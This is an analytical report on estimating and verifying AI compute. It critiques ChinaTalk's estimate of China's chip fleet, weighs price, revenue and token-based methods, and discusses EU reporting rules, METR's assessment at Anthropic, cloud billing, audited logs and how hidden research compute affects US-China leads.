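To estimate training compute, ChinaTalk starts with the chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for V3 and raises them by half, because it suspects that Chinese laboratories understate their compute. It applies this figure to five large companies, ten mid-sized laboratories and five state or military organisations, then adds compute for video models, driving simulation and research, for a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. ChinaTalk assumes that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, which gives each chip 2,336 useful hours, so the work requires 128,000 H100e.

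The two pools total about 558,000 H100e, which ChinaTalk calls the minimum installed base. ChinaTalk then divides this figure by a fleet utilisation of 20% to get 2.8 million H100e. The result is 5.6 million at 10% utilisation and 1.9 million at 30%.

The last division appears to count idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips China has ever bought that is in use at a given moment. Its list of idle chips includes training hardware between runs, reserve capacity, chips in transit, and new clusters that are still starting up. But the estimate of 128,000 training chips already allows for eight idle months a year, and the estimate of 431,000 serving chips already includes the 45% that are waiting for work.

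Under ChinaTalk's own definition, the fleet size is the number of active chips divided by 20%. Serving keeps 237,000 chips busy. The 298 million chip-hours of training, spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, keep another 34,000 busy on average. The total of 271,000 active chips implies a fleet of about 1.4 million.

| Fleet utilisation | ChinaTalk's result | Result from active chips only |
|---|---|---|
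| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

Dividing ChinaTalk's 558,000 by 20% would be valid if the 20% were the share of purchased chips that companies have put into service at all. But four fifths of China's chips would then have to be in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about installation delays, 60% to 80% of the world's chips are in operation. With those shares, 558,000 would imply a fleet of only 0.7 to 0.9 million.

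ChinaTalk later wrote in *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* that its two approaches had converged on roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e. With the double counting removed, the central demand estimate is about half the supply count and below 1.8 million, the bottom of the supply range. The two agree again only if fleet utilisation is about 10%, the lowest level ChinaTalk considers plausible. Neither estimate was adjusted to match the other, because the numbers were not shared until both articles were finished. But the demand method could have matched almost any supply count between 1.9 and 5.6 million H100e, depending on the utilisation chosen between 10% and 30%.

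Xinhua reports an official operating rate of 71.4% for China's computing facilities at the end of June 2026. Dividing 271,000 H100e by that rate gives 380,000 H100e, fewer than ChinaTalk counts in legal imports alone. The official rate may well measure how much rack space is occupied, which is weak evidence of how many chips are working.

### Weak points in the workload figures

Even the 1.4 million figure depends on assumed workloads that conflict with reported token volumes. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, ChinaTalk's entire serving pool could process 4.6 trillion tokens a day, far below the 100 trillion a day that the National Data Administration reported at the end of 2025. A reader raised this objection in the comments on ChinaTalk, calculating that 140 trillion tokens a day would imply 7.3 million H100e.

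The reader's arithmetic is correct, but the throughput is the more likely source of the error. At DeepSeek's rate, 140 trillion tokens would take 330,000 H100e, and 100 trillion would take 234,000. The second number is close to ChinaTalk's 237,000 only by coincidence, because ChinaTalk's figure also covers recommendation and surveillance systems that mostly don't process language tokens.

ChinaTalk uses inconsistent throughputs. It estimates that 300 million casual users, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e, which implies 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour, 16 times the rate it uses for businesses. ChinaTalk doesn't explain a gap of that size, though casual users may get smaller models and businesses send longer prompts.

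The training estimate, by contrast, is probably too low. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over roughly a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million over a similar period. At $2 per H100e-hour, these sums together would buy 178 million hours, or 60% of ChinaTalk's total for all of China, yet neither company is among the five large ones, which include ByteDance and Alibaba. If the true total were three times ChinaTalk's, training would keep about 102,000 chips busy, and the fleet at 20% utilisation would be 1.7 million chips.

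These errors push the result in different directions. The demand method suggests which workloads matter, but it can't confirm a chip count to within a factor of two.

### What a price reveals

A seller that isn't losing money on a token must spend no more on it than the customer pays. This puts a lower limit on throughput:

*tokens per chip-hour ≥ cost of a chip-hour ÷ price per token*

If a chip costs $2 an hour and a million tokens sell for $1, each chip must process at least 2 million tokens an hour to cover its cost. Dividing a company's revenue by the cost of a chip-hour gives the most chip-hours it could have used to earn that revenue without a loss.

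DeepSeek's disclosure shows how loose these limits can be. The company valued its chips at $2 an hour, which put the cost of a day's serving at $87,072. At R1's prices, all the tokens it processed that day would have brought in $562,027, or 6.5 times the cost. An outsider who knew this theoretical revenue and assumed that DeepSeek broke even would have estimated 11,700 chips instead of 1,814.

DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the company gave discounts at night, and its app and website were free. If the day's true revenue was below $87,072, the same calculation would have given too few chips instead of too many.

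A token price also implies an upper limit on a model's size, since a larger model takes more arithmetic per token. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens on Moonshot's own service. At $2 per chip-hour, an H100 would have to generate at least 139 tokens per second to cover its cost. If the chip ran at 10% of its rated 16-bit speed, the model could have at most about 360 billion active parameters. Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion, so the limit is correct but about eleven times the actual number.

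Comparing two models' prices can give a tighter result, but the analyst has to guess the margins. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of 50% and that Moonshot sells close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 about 3.75 times as expensive to run. If OpenAI's margin were 80%, the ratio would be only 1.5. Estimates of GPT-5's active parameters from its price also depend on a guessed margin.

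Prices can also change when the compute per token doesn't. A reader commented on ChinaTalk that Moonshot raised its API prices by 58% when it released Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI notes that K2.6 appears to share its core architecture with its predecessor, K2.5, including the number of active parameters. An analyst who inferred size from price would have concluded that Moonshot had built a much larger model. HK01 reports that Zhipu also raised the API price of its main model, by 83% in early 2026, and that usage still grew about 400%.

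### What revenue reveals

Dividing revenue by the average price per token gives an estimate of token volume for companies that don't disclose it. OhmyNews' *미국 '초고가 두뇌' vs. 중국 '초저가 인프라', 승자는 누구?* (2026) does this for Anthropic. It attributes 80% of the company's annualised revenue of $47 billion in May 2026 to the API, which comes to $103 million a day. From this it estimates a volume of 10 to 20 trillion tokens a day, which implies an average price of $5 to $10 per million tokens.

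That price could be much too high, because input read from a cache is billed at a reduced price. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys a software engineer about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, if the model reads 25 tokens for each one it writes and 80% of the input comes from the cache. Including the input, that is 130 million tokens, or $2.30 per million. If all of Anthropic's API customers had used Claude this way, $103 million would have bought about 45 trillion tokens a day.

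OhmyNews concludes that ByteDance processes 9 to 18 times as many tokens as Anthropic. The ratio is 4 if Anthropic processes 45 trillion tokens to ByteDance's 180 trillion. Anthropic's accounts suggest that neither ratio is a good guide to the two companies' relative serving compute. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If it paid about $1.15 per H100e-hour, as its spending and estimated fleet imply, it used an average of around 480,000 H100e to serve them. ByteDance would need about 420,000 H100e to process its tokens at DeepSeek's throughput. Anthropic may therefore use at least as much compute as ByteDance to serve a small fraction of the tokens.

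The comparison is rough because ByteDance hasn't disclosed its throughput, and the spending covers six months while the token estimate is for May. Still, 10 to 45 trillion tokens a day on 480,000 H100e is 0.9 to 3.9 million tokens per H100e-hour, far below DeepSeek's 17.8 million. Anthropic's models are probably larger, and its customers may send longer prompts. ChinaTalk's 0.8 million is close to the bottom of this range, so it may fit large American models better than the Chinese models whose compute ChinaTalk was estimating.

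Revenue is not a reliable guide to how much compute a free service uses. According to 凤凰网科技, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that the Doubao app earned less than a million yuan (about $150,000) a day from more than 200 million daily users. That would pay for at most about 3,000 chips at $2 an hour each. If even a tenth of ByteDance's 180 trillion daily tokens came from the app, it would need around 42,000 chips at DeepSeek's throughput. ByteDance can pay for these from its other businesses, so the app's revenue can't be used to set an upper bound on its compute.

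Chip costs also differ between companies. Google's own chips probably cost it less than $1 per H100e-hour, while the price it agreed to pay SpaceX may be about $4.50. A dollar of revenue could therefore cover more than four times as much compute on the cheaper chips. Revenue growth is also a poor guide, since Anthropic's revenue rose much faster than its serving costs. To turn a ratio of two companies' revenues into a compute lead, an analyst would need to know both companies' margins, free usage and chip prices.

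### World demand and the supply of chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared world token demand with the capacity of Nvidia's newest chips, which provides a check on the volume method at the largest scale. Exponential View estimates demand at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Epoch AI finds that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could meet all of this demand with a model like Kimi K2.6, at least at short and medium prompt lengths.

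The spare capacity is larger than this, because Exponential View's figure is for tokens processed, while Epoch AI's capacity figures cover only output. If the 5 billion tokens include input, they would take up about 3% of Blackwell capacity at the short and medium lengths and 8% at the longest. Blackwells also made up only about 40% of the world's AI compute.

Yet companies behave as if serving capacity were scarce. Anthropic has cut quotas at peak hours, and OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on serving in 2025. Some of the difference must come from real services running well below benchmark throughput, and some from companies serving models larger than Kimi K2.6. Training and research also occupy many of the chips. Combining published token totals with benchmark throughput would therefore probably underestimate serving compute by a wide margin.

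Epoch AI nevertheless expects a shortage because demand is growing so fast. Token volumes at Google and worldwide have been rising about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. Epoch AI also estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or Meta reportedly do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. At the longest prompt length, the Blackwells could produce only 500 million.

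That calculation describes possible demand, and Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. Epoch AI doesn't know how large the models behind today's tokens are, and more efficient models could serve the same uses with less compute. Token growth can also be a misleading guide to a compute lead. A laboratory's token volume could grow tenfold in a year while its serving compute grows much less, because the laboratory has moved many users to smaller models.

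### Tokens that nobody sells

Token volumes and revenue cover only what a company sells or gives away, so they exclude RL rollouts, which reach no customer. A laboratory using 100,000 H100e to generate rollouts at DeepSeek's output rate of 3.9 million tokens per H100e-hour would produce more than 9 trillion tokens a day, and none of its published usage figures would change.

Internal use is also growing. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 2 trillion a day, almost a tenth of the volume reported for OpenAI's entire API. AI agents that run experiments or write code for a laboratory add to its research compute, but laboratories seldom say whether their published totals include such use. Google's total "across our surfaces", for example, may or may not include it.

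Subtracting serving compute from a laboratory's chip count gives an almost useless estimate of what is left for research, because throughput is so uncertain. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and the following May it reported 105 trillion tokens a day. Serving those tokens at DeepSeek's throughput would leave more than 3 million H100e, while at ChinaTalk's it would take more chips than Google had.

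## Reporting rules and inspection by outsiders

Chip counts and token volumes don't show how much of a laboratory's fleet is used for research, or how much of that research is reinforcement learning. The laboratory's own records would show both. Regulators, invited evaluators and cloud providers can see some of those records, or could if the law required it.

| Measure | Missing quantity it could supply | Who would see it | What stays hidden |
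|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-compute figure | FLOP for one model, including RL and synthetic data | European Commission | Most experiments, serving, idle chips |
| Evaluators inside a laboratory | Split between pretraining, RL, experiments and serving | The evaluators, and the public if the company agrees | Whatever the company withholds or redacts |
| Cloud providers' billing records | Chip-hours for each customer | A government agency | What the customer did with the chips |
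| Audited workload logs | All uses, including idle time | The public, as broad percentages | Compute that never enters the logs |

### How the European Union counts training compute

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This total includes compute for all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL fits that description, although the Act doesn't name it among the examples. Serving happens after deployment, so it isn't counted. The total is also calculated for a single model, so it would include little of the compute used for experiments on abandoned models.

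A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Most developers of smaller models must record training compute in technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request, but neither rule requires developers to make the figure public.

The Commission's guidelines include the hardware formula that outside analysts use (chips × time × rated speed × utilisation), but a developer can enter measured values for each stage, while an outsider has to guess them.

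Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, apply the formula to a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalistic work. They started from Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-397B and trained it further. They calculated a total of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, using a separate utilisation figure for each stage.

An outsider could have estimated the reported total fairly closely. Thomson Reuters had at most 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and the final run for the large model took three weeks, so it used at most about 185,000 chip-hours. A B200 is rated at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the chips could have performed at most 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 10% utilisation and 6 × 10^23 at 40%. The reported total implies about 31% utilisation if every chip ran throughout. For this model, the legal calculation therefore removes a fourfold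 uncertainty, which comes mostly from not knowing how much of the run was RL.

The result still depends on which chips a developer counts. Suppose 32 of 368 chips are used during RL only to run a model that scores answers. Leaving them out lowers the chip count by 9%, even though the model being trained couldn't learn without the scores. *RSIMed* (2026), a report on a small medical model, counts GPU-hours only for the chips in its training server, although the models that propose tasks and score answers run on a separate one. Its FLOP estimate includes that work, along with generating rollouts and updating the model. Applying the Commission's formula to the GPU-hours would therefore miss the second server.

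Thomson's total is very unlikely to include Alibaba's pretraining. The base model has 17 billion active parameters, so pretraining it on, for illustration, 30 trillion tokens would take 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, almost seven times Thomson's total. That total also covers little of the development work. Chen and colleagues put the final run at under $450,000 and total development at about $40 million, most of which went on research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse. The $40 million includes salaries and payments to legal experts, but even if only a tenth of it paid for compute, the final run would be about 11% of the compute bill, similar to the shares that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI and Z.ai.

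A regulator that received accurate figures under these rules could correct a database of training runs by adding the RL compute that outsiders can't see, but it still couldn't work out a laboratory's total research compute.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, has probably come closer than any other outsider to the compute records of a leading laboratory. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they received data on training and compute, received results for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. The data included metrics for pretraining and RL and the training compute used in each area, which outsiders have to guess for every closed model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic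 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It thought the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

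METR also learned of training runs that no public database could have listed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's assessment covers three unreleased models, whose training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October. An analyst who ranked Anthropic by its released models that autumn would have missed all three.

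Very little of this evidence reached the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

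METR's main public conclusion about compute is qualitative. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster than before. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. He uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by R&D compute to the power of 0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46. If the company also doubles compute to test the extra ideas, progress is twice as fast.

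Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this, and that allowing for it cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to below 50%. His estimate depends on an assumed relationship between labour and compute, and on compute having grown in step with the help from AI. Anthropic's accounts show that spending on research compute rose about fivefold in a year, but that spending covers both experiments and final training runs. A figure for experiments alone would test his argument, but only Anthropic or someone with access to its records could provide one.

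Access also lets an evaluator disagree with a company from the same evidence. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the private version of its August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. But such reviews depend on what the company chooses to share. In 2025, METR reviewed another Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. None of these would reveal a cluster that the company's documents omitted and its staff didn't mention.

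### Will embedded evaluators see compute allocation?

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators from several independent organisations. The evaluators are to have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. Their tasks include monitoring the metrics that Anthropic had proposed for the public, including compute allocation. If Anthropic keeps to the plan, the evaluators will see how it divides its compute.

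The commitment to embedded evaluators doesn't settle how much the evaluators may publish. METR's assessment is a poor precedent for those terms because it was a separate project. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it began well before the commitment, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

To measure a lead, the evaluators would need to publish only a few numbers, such as the H100e-hours used for pretraining, RL, experiments and serving in the same quarter. They would need to cover more than one laboratory and use the same definitions for each. If they published perfect figures for Anthropic alone, any lead over it would still be as uncertain as the estimate for its competitor.

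### What cloud providers could report

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their suppliers already hold some of the missing numbers. A cloud company has to know which customer reserved which chips, and for how long, to bill for them. Adding up those hours across suppliers would directly give the size of Anthropic's fleet, for which the best public estimate has a twofold range.

Billing records would reveal much less about Google DeepMind, whose parent owns the chips, unless the law also required Google to report on its own laboratory. Adding up reports could also count some chips twice. For example, if Google sublets the chips it rents from SpaceX, both companies could report the same chip-hours.

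Governments have proposed collecting some of this information. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

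The Remote Access Security Act deals with licensing rather than reporting. It would extend American export-control law to the remote use of controlled chips, so the Commerce Department could require licences for that use as it does for shipments. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The department's rule of November 2026 already restricts large rentals by Chinese-headquartered companies, so the bill would now mainly write that power into statute.

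Customer identification would help most with estimates of China's compute, because rented chips are the largest and least certain part of it. Verifying the customer's name on each contract would narrow ChinaTalk's threefold range for rented chips, if the checks also identified the parent company behind a subsidiary or shell company. American rules would still miss rentals from foreign providers they don't cover.

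### Can a provider tell training from serving?

A cloud provider can also measure electricity use and network traffic without reading a customer's data. Pretraining should be fairly easy to recognise from these measurements, because thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks and constantly exchange updates. When a model is serving users, by contrast, requests arrive from outside the data centre, answers go back, and the load rises and falls with the time of day.

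RL is harder to classify because it combines the patterns of training and serving. If a provider had classified all of Olmo 3 32B Think's text generation during RL as serving, it would have counted only the learning as training and underestimated RL chip-hours by a factor of 3.5.

The same mistake has a much smaller effect on the serving total. In the invented laboratory from the start of this report, final runs used 12 million H100e-hours for RL and customers used 84 million. Misclassifying rollouts at Olmo's ratio would cut RL to 3.4 million and raise serving to 92.6 million, an increase of 10%. Checking whether the serving figure is plausible would probably not catch the error.

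Two signs could help a provider recognise rollouts. Most of the generated text stays inside the developer's systems, and the servers generating it keep receiving new copies of the parameters, whereas a model serving customers can keep the same parameters for weeks. Frequent large transfers to many servers, with little traffic to users, would therefore suggest RL.

These signs are less reliable for other internal work. A model that generates synthetic data or writes code for staff also sends little to customers, and its parameters stay fixed. Rollouts that use a web browser create outside traffic. A developer that wanted to hide RL could generate rollouts on the servers that answer customers, or send out new parameters at irregular times. Traffic patterns could therefore support a developer's account of its workloads, but they are weak evidence if the developer is trying to mislead.

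### Audited logs

Dean and Larsen propose starting from the developer's logs. Each entry would record a job's GPU-hours, chip type, time and user. For inference, the developer would also log the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training, which could identify RL rollouts even when they look like serving. Their scheme initially classifies rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents.

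The company would convert the hours to a common unit, estimate idle compute, and publish a breakdown of its compute use, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In an illustrative disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D (research that makes models more capable) and 7% is idle.

That would provide most of the data needed to compare research compute, but not the size of the RL stage, because pretraining, RL and experiments all fall under capabilities R&D. Dean and Larsen designed the categories to verify a slowdown in AI development, for which separating them matters less. The logs should contain enough detail for an auditor to publish RL compute separately.

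They acknowledge that a company could cheat their basic scheme by running research on outside chips that never enter the database, or by labeling capabilities work as something else. They argue that additional checks could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the 5% that the invented laboratory used for RL in its final runs. An audit could then give a good estimate of total research compute but a poor estimate of RL compute.

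### Secrecy and disclosure

McCandlish defends Anthropic's redactions by saying that the details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and says the company is still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

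This argument is strongest for information about methods. Competitors could also learn where to put their own chips from a sudden rise in one laboratory's RL share, even without knowing how it trains its models. The argument is much weaker for totals. Anthropic's prospectus already shows what the company spends on research and on serving customers, and a figure for RL hours published a year late would be of limited use to a rival that had since changed its methods.

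The case for disclosure is that outsiders otherwise have to take someone's word. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers can't see that evidence, so they can't compare METR's interpretation with their own. Anthropic itself argues that the public needs more information as the world considers slowing AI development.

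Confidential reporting avoids some of this conflict, because a regulator can compare two laboratories without showing either one the other's figures. It would improve only the government's estimate of a lead, unless the regulator published the ratio or a range.

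## How much unreported compute can change an estimated lead

An estimated lead compares only the compute that outsiders can see. To correct it, an analyst needs each developer's hidden-compute ratio, which is its unreported compute divided by the part outsiders can estimate. A developer with a ratio of 3 has four times as much compute as the visible part. Dividing the leader's total by the follower's gives:

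*true ratio = estimated ratio × (1 + leader's hidden-compute ratio) ÷ (1 + follower's hidden-compute ratio)*

Suppose a leader appears to have three times the follower's compute, and each has nine times as much hidden compute as visible compute. Outsiders then underestimate both totals tenfold, but the lead is still threefold because the two corrections cancel. Industry-wide growth in RL therefore distorts an estimated lead only if the ratio of hidden to visible compute differs between developers.

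### Correcting a lead based on training runs

In the cases below, the two developers look equal to outsiders. In the RL case, the leader uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, which is how Ord read xAI's chart for Grok 4. The follower's RL compute is a tenth of its pretraining compute, close to Olmo 3's share of chip-hours. Both use the same amount of pretraining compute, so the leader's total is about 1.8 times the follower's (2 / 1.1).

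If outsiders can see the whole final run but no experiments, each developer's total research compute is the final run's compute divided by that run's share of the total. The table uses the shares that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI (9.6%), MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%).

| What outsiders see | Leader | Follower | True ratio | Months at 4-fold growth | Months at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
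| Pretraining | RL equals pretraining | RL is a tenth of pretraining | 1.8 | 5 | 8 |
| Final runs | Final runs are 9.6% of research | Final runs are 22.6% of research | 2.4 | 7 | 11 |
| Final runs | Final runs are 9.6% of research | Final runs are 12.3% of research | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Pretraining | RL equals pretraining, final runs are 9.6% | RL is a tenth of pretraining, final runs are 22.6% | 4.3 | 13 | 19 |

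The last row combines the RL case with the larger difference in experiments. It is close to a worst case for these inputs, because the leader has the larger hidden share at both steps.

These results depend on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or FLOP. If RL runs at a third of the utilisation of pretraining at both developers, the 1.8-fold lead in chip-hours is only a 1.3-fold lead in FLOP. The ratio of 2.4 is also uncertain because it depends on the cost of MiniMax's video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu's range for that cost gives ratios from about 1.6 to 5 when the company's other costs are held fixed.

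The correction can also shrink a lead. If the leader's final runs took 22.6% of its research compute and the follower's took 9.6%, the correction would multiply the estimated ratio by 0.42, which could reverse a small lead but not a large one. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 table of large models, American training compute exceeds Chinese by 13 to 1. If each country's final-run share were between 9.6% and 22.6%, the ratio in research compute would be between 5.5 and 31.

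The hidden part may have grown since those estimates. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. At the late-2026 shares, an outsider who saw only pretraining would miss almost eight times as much compute in post-training. If a follower matched the leader's pretraining compute and used a tenth of that amount for RL, the true lead would be about 8 to 1, even though the visible compute was equal.

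That comparison is probably unfair to the follower. A share as large as 55% most likely includes post-training experiments as well as final RL runs, so the comparison should include the follower's experiments too. With final runs at 22.6% of research compute, the follower's total rises to 4.9 times its pretraining compute and the lead falls to 1.8. The 55% is also a projection and covers two American companies. If Chinese developers have moved towards post-training just as quickly, most of the distortion cancels.

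Chinese developers may lag in experiments. Qian writes that compute shortages leave their researchers less free to try new ideas than American researchers. If so, Chinese developers would have lower hidden-compute ratios, and estimates based on final runs would understate the American lead. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and no national figure exists for either country.

### What the months mean

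The months in the table come from the conversion formula at the start of the report, which uses the follower's growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, but the follower may grow more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and China's industry ministry reports 2.8-fold growth. Using the slowest of these rates instead of the fastest lengthens the estimated lead by half, even if no one's current compute changes.

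Policymakers could easily read too much into such numbers. Qian quotes Dario Amodei's argument that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. The relevant lead is the capability lag, the time between one developer's model reaching a level of performance and another's matching it. A seven-month compute lead would not provide seven months to slow down, because the follower may reach the same performance with much less compute.

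GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 show how much a lead estimated from compute can differ from one estimated from capability. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24 in the data behind its capability comparison. That is an 11-fold gap, or 21 months if compute grows fourfold a year. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The uncertainty intervals for the two scores overlap. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 "Speculative", but even at 3 × 10^25 FLOP the compute gap would be 14 months.

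### Correcting a lead based on chips

A chip count already includes experiments and RL, but it mixes them with serving. To compare research compute, the analyst has to multiply by the share of chips each side uses for research:

*research ratio = stock ratio × leader's research share ÷ follower's research share*

Epoch AI's customs-based estimates put 72% of AI compute in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. The United States would have less research compute than China only if the share of its compute used for research were less than 14% of China's share. For example, if China used 60% of its compute for research, the United States would have to use less than about 8%.

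The break-even point depends on how chips are counted. Counted by ownership, the five largest American owners lead China by 13 to 1, and the break-even point is about 8% of China's share. If China has access to 4.8 million H100e, the top of ChinaTalk's range, and American users have every other chip, the break-even point is 32% of China's share.

OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research in 2025, but the share for the whole United States must be lower because many of the country's chips are used for cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems. The five leading laboratories used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If half of that went to research and nobody else in the country did any, American research would have used about 3 million H100e. If the United States held 72% of the 20 million H100e sold by then, it had 14.4 million, and research used 21% of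 them. The United States would still have had 1.5 times as much research compute as China, even if every chip located in China had been used only for research.

This assumes that the laboratories' chips are all in the United States and that the customs-based shares, which may cover part of 2026, also held at the end of 2025. It also leaves out the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

### Five American laboratories against all of China

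Counting the rented chips makes the comparison much closer. The next table shows the ratio of the five laboratories' 3 million research H100e to the research compute China would have at ChinaTalk's low, central and high estimates of China's total compute.

| China's total (H100e) | Ratio if China uses all of it for research | Ratio if China uses half for research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 1.7 | 3.4 |
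| 2.8 million | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 4.8 million | 0.6 | 1.3 |

At ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's compute, the research compute of five American companies roughly equals or slightly exceeds all the compute available to China. At the upper estimate, China would have more research compute than the five companies if it used over 64% of its chips for research. Unreported use of chips for research could therefore erase the American lead, but only if China has far more chips than the central estimate and uses most of them for research.

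The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Each laboratory uses half of its chips for research. This is OpenAI's share of spending in 2025, and neither Google DeepMind nor Meta has published a comparable figure. At two thirds, Anthropic's share in the first half of 2026, the five would have about 4 million research H100e.
- The central estimates for the laboratories are right. If their errors are independent, the combined total has a 90% range of about 5.2 to 7.5 million H100e, and half of that is 2.6 to 3.7 million.
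- All of China's chips are working. If only 60% to 80% were, as Epoch AI's assumptions about installation delays imply for the world, 2.8 million would fall to between 1.7 and 2.2 million.
- One H100e is equally useful everywhere.
- Only the five laboratories count on the American side. Research at Microsoft, Amazon, universities and smaller developers is excluded.

The comparison is also between five companies and a whole country. The five can't pool their chips, and neither can the many Chinese companies, state bodies and military organisations that share China's total. Half of OpenAI's fleet is about 870,000 H100e, all controlled by one company. No public estimate shows whether any Chinese developer has that much, so even with equal national totals, the two sides might not be able to carry out equally large training runs.

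### Comparison with capability lags

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average on the ECI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found that the best open-weight models lag closed ones by four months on average. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but the two groups are not the same.

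Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar narrowing. According to NDTV, the institute estimated that leading Chinese open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

These lags are much shorter than the compute gap, which is 17 months for a stock ratio of 7.2 at fourfold annual growth. Hidden chips in China couldn't plausibly explain the difference. A seven-month gap in compute would imply a ratio of only 2.2. With 14.4 million H100e in the United States, China would need 6.4 million to reach that ratio, more than the 5.6 million that Epoch AI's shares leave for the entire rest of the world. Epoch AI also thinks smuggled chips are unlikely to add up to the millions needed to significantly close the gap with the largest American owners.

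Copying better explains part of the difference. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of training on millions of exchanges with its models. If that is true, part of the compute behind their models' performance was Anthropic's. Denain and Wu mention Andon Labs' finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they consider this very weak evidence of copying because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

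A follower can also copy without access to anyone's model. Epoch AI points out that several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. In biology, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release despite limited public information. Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers are large enough to close the gap with the leaders. Still, spillovers may turn a long compute gap into a short capability lag.

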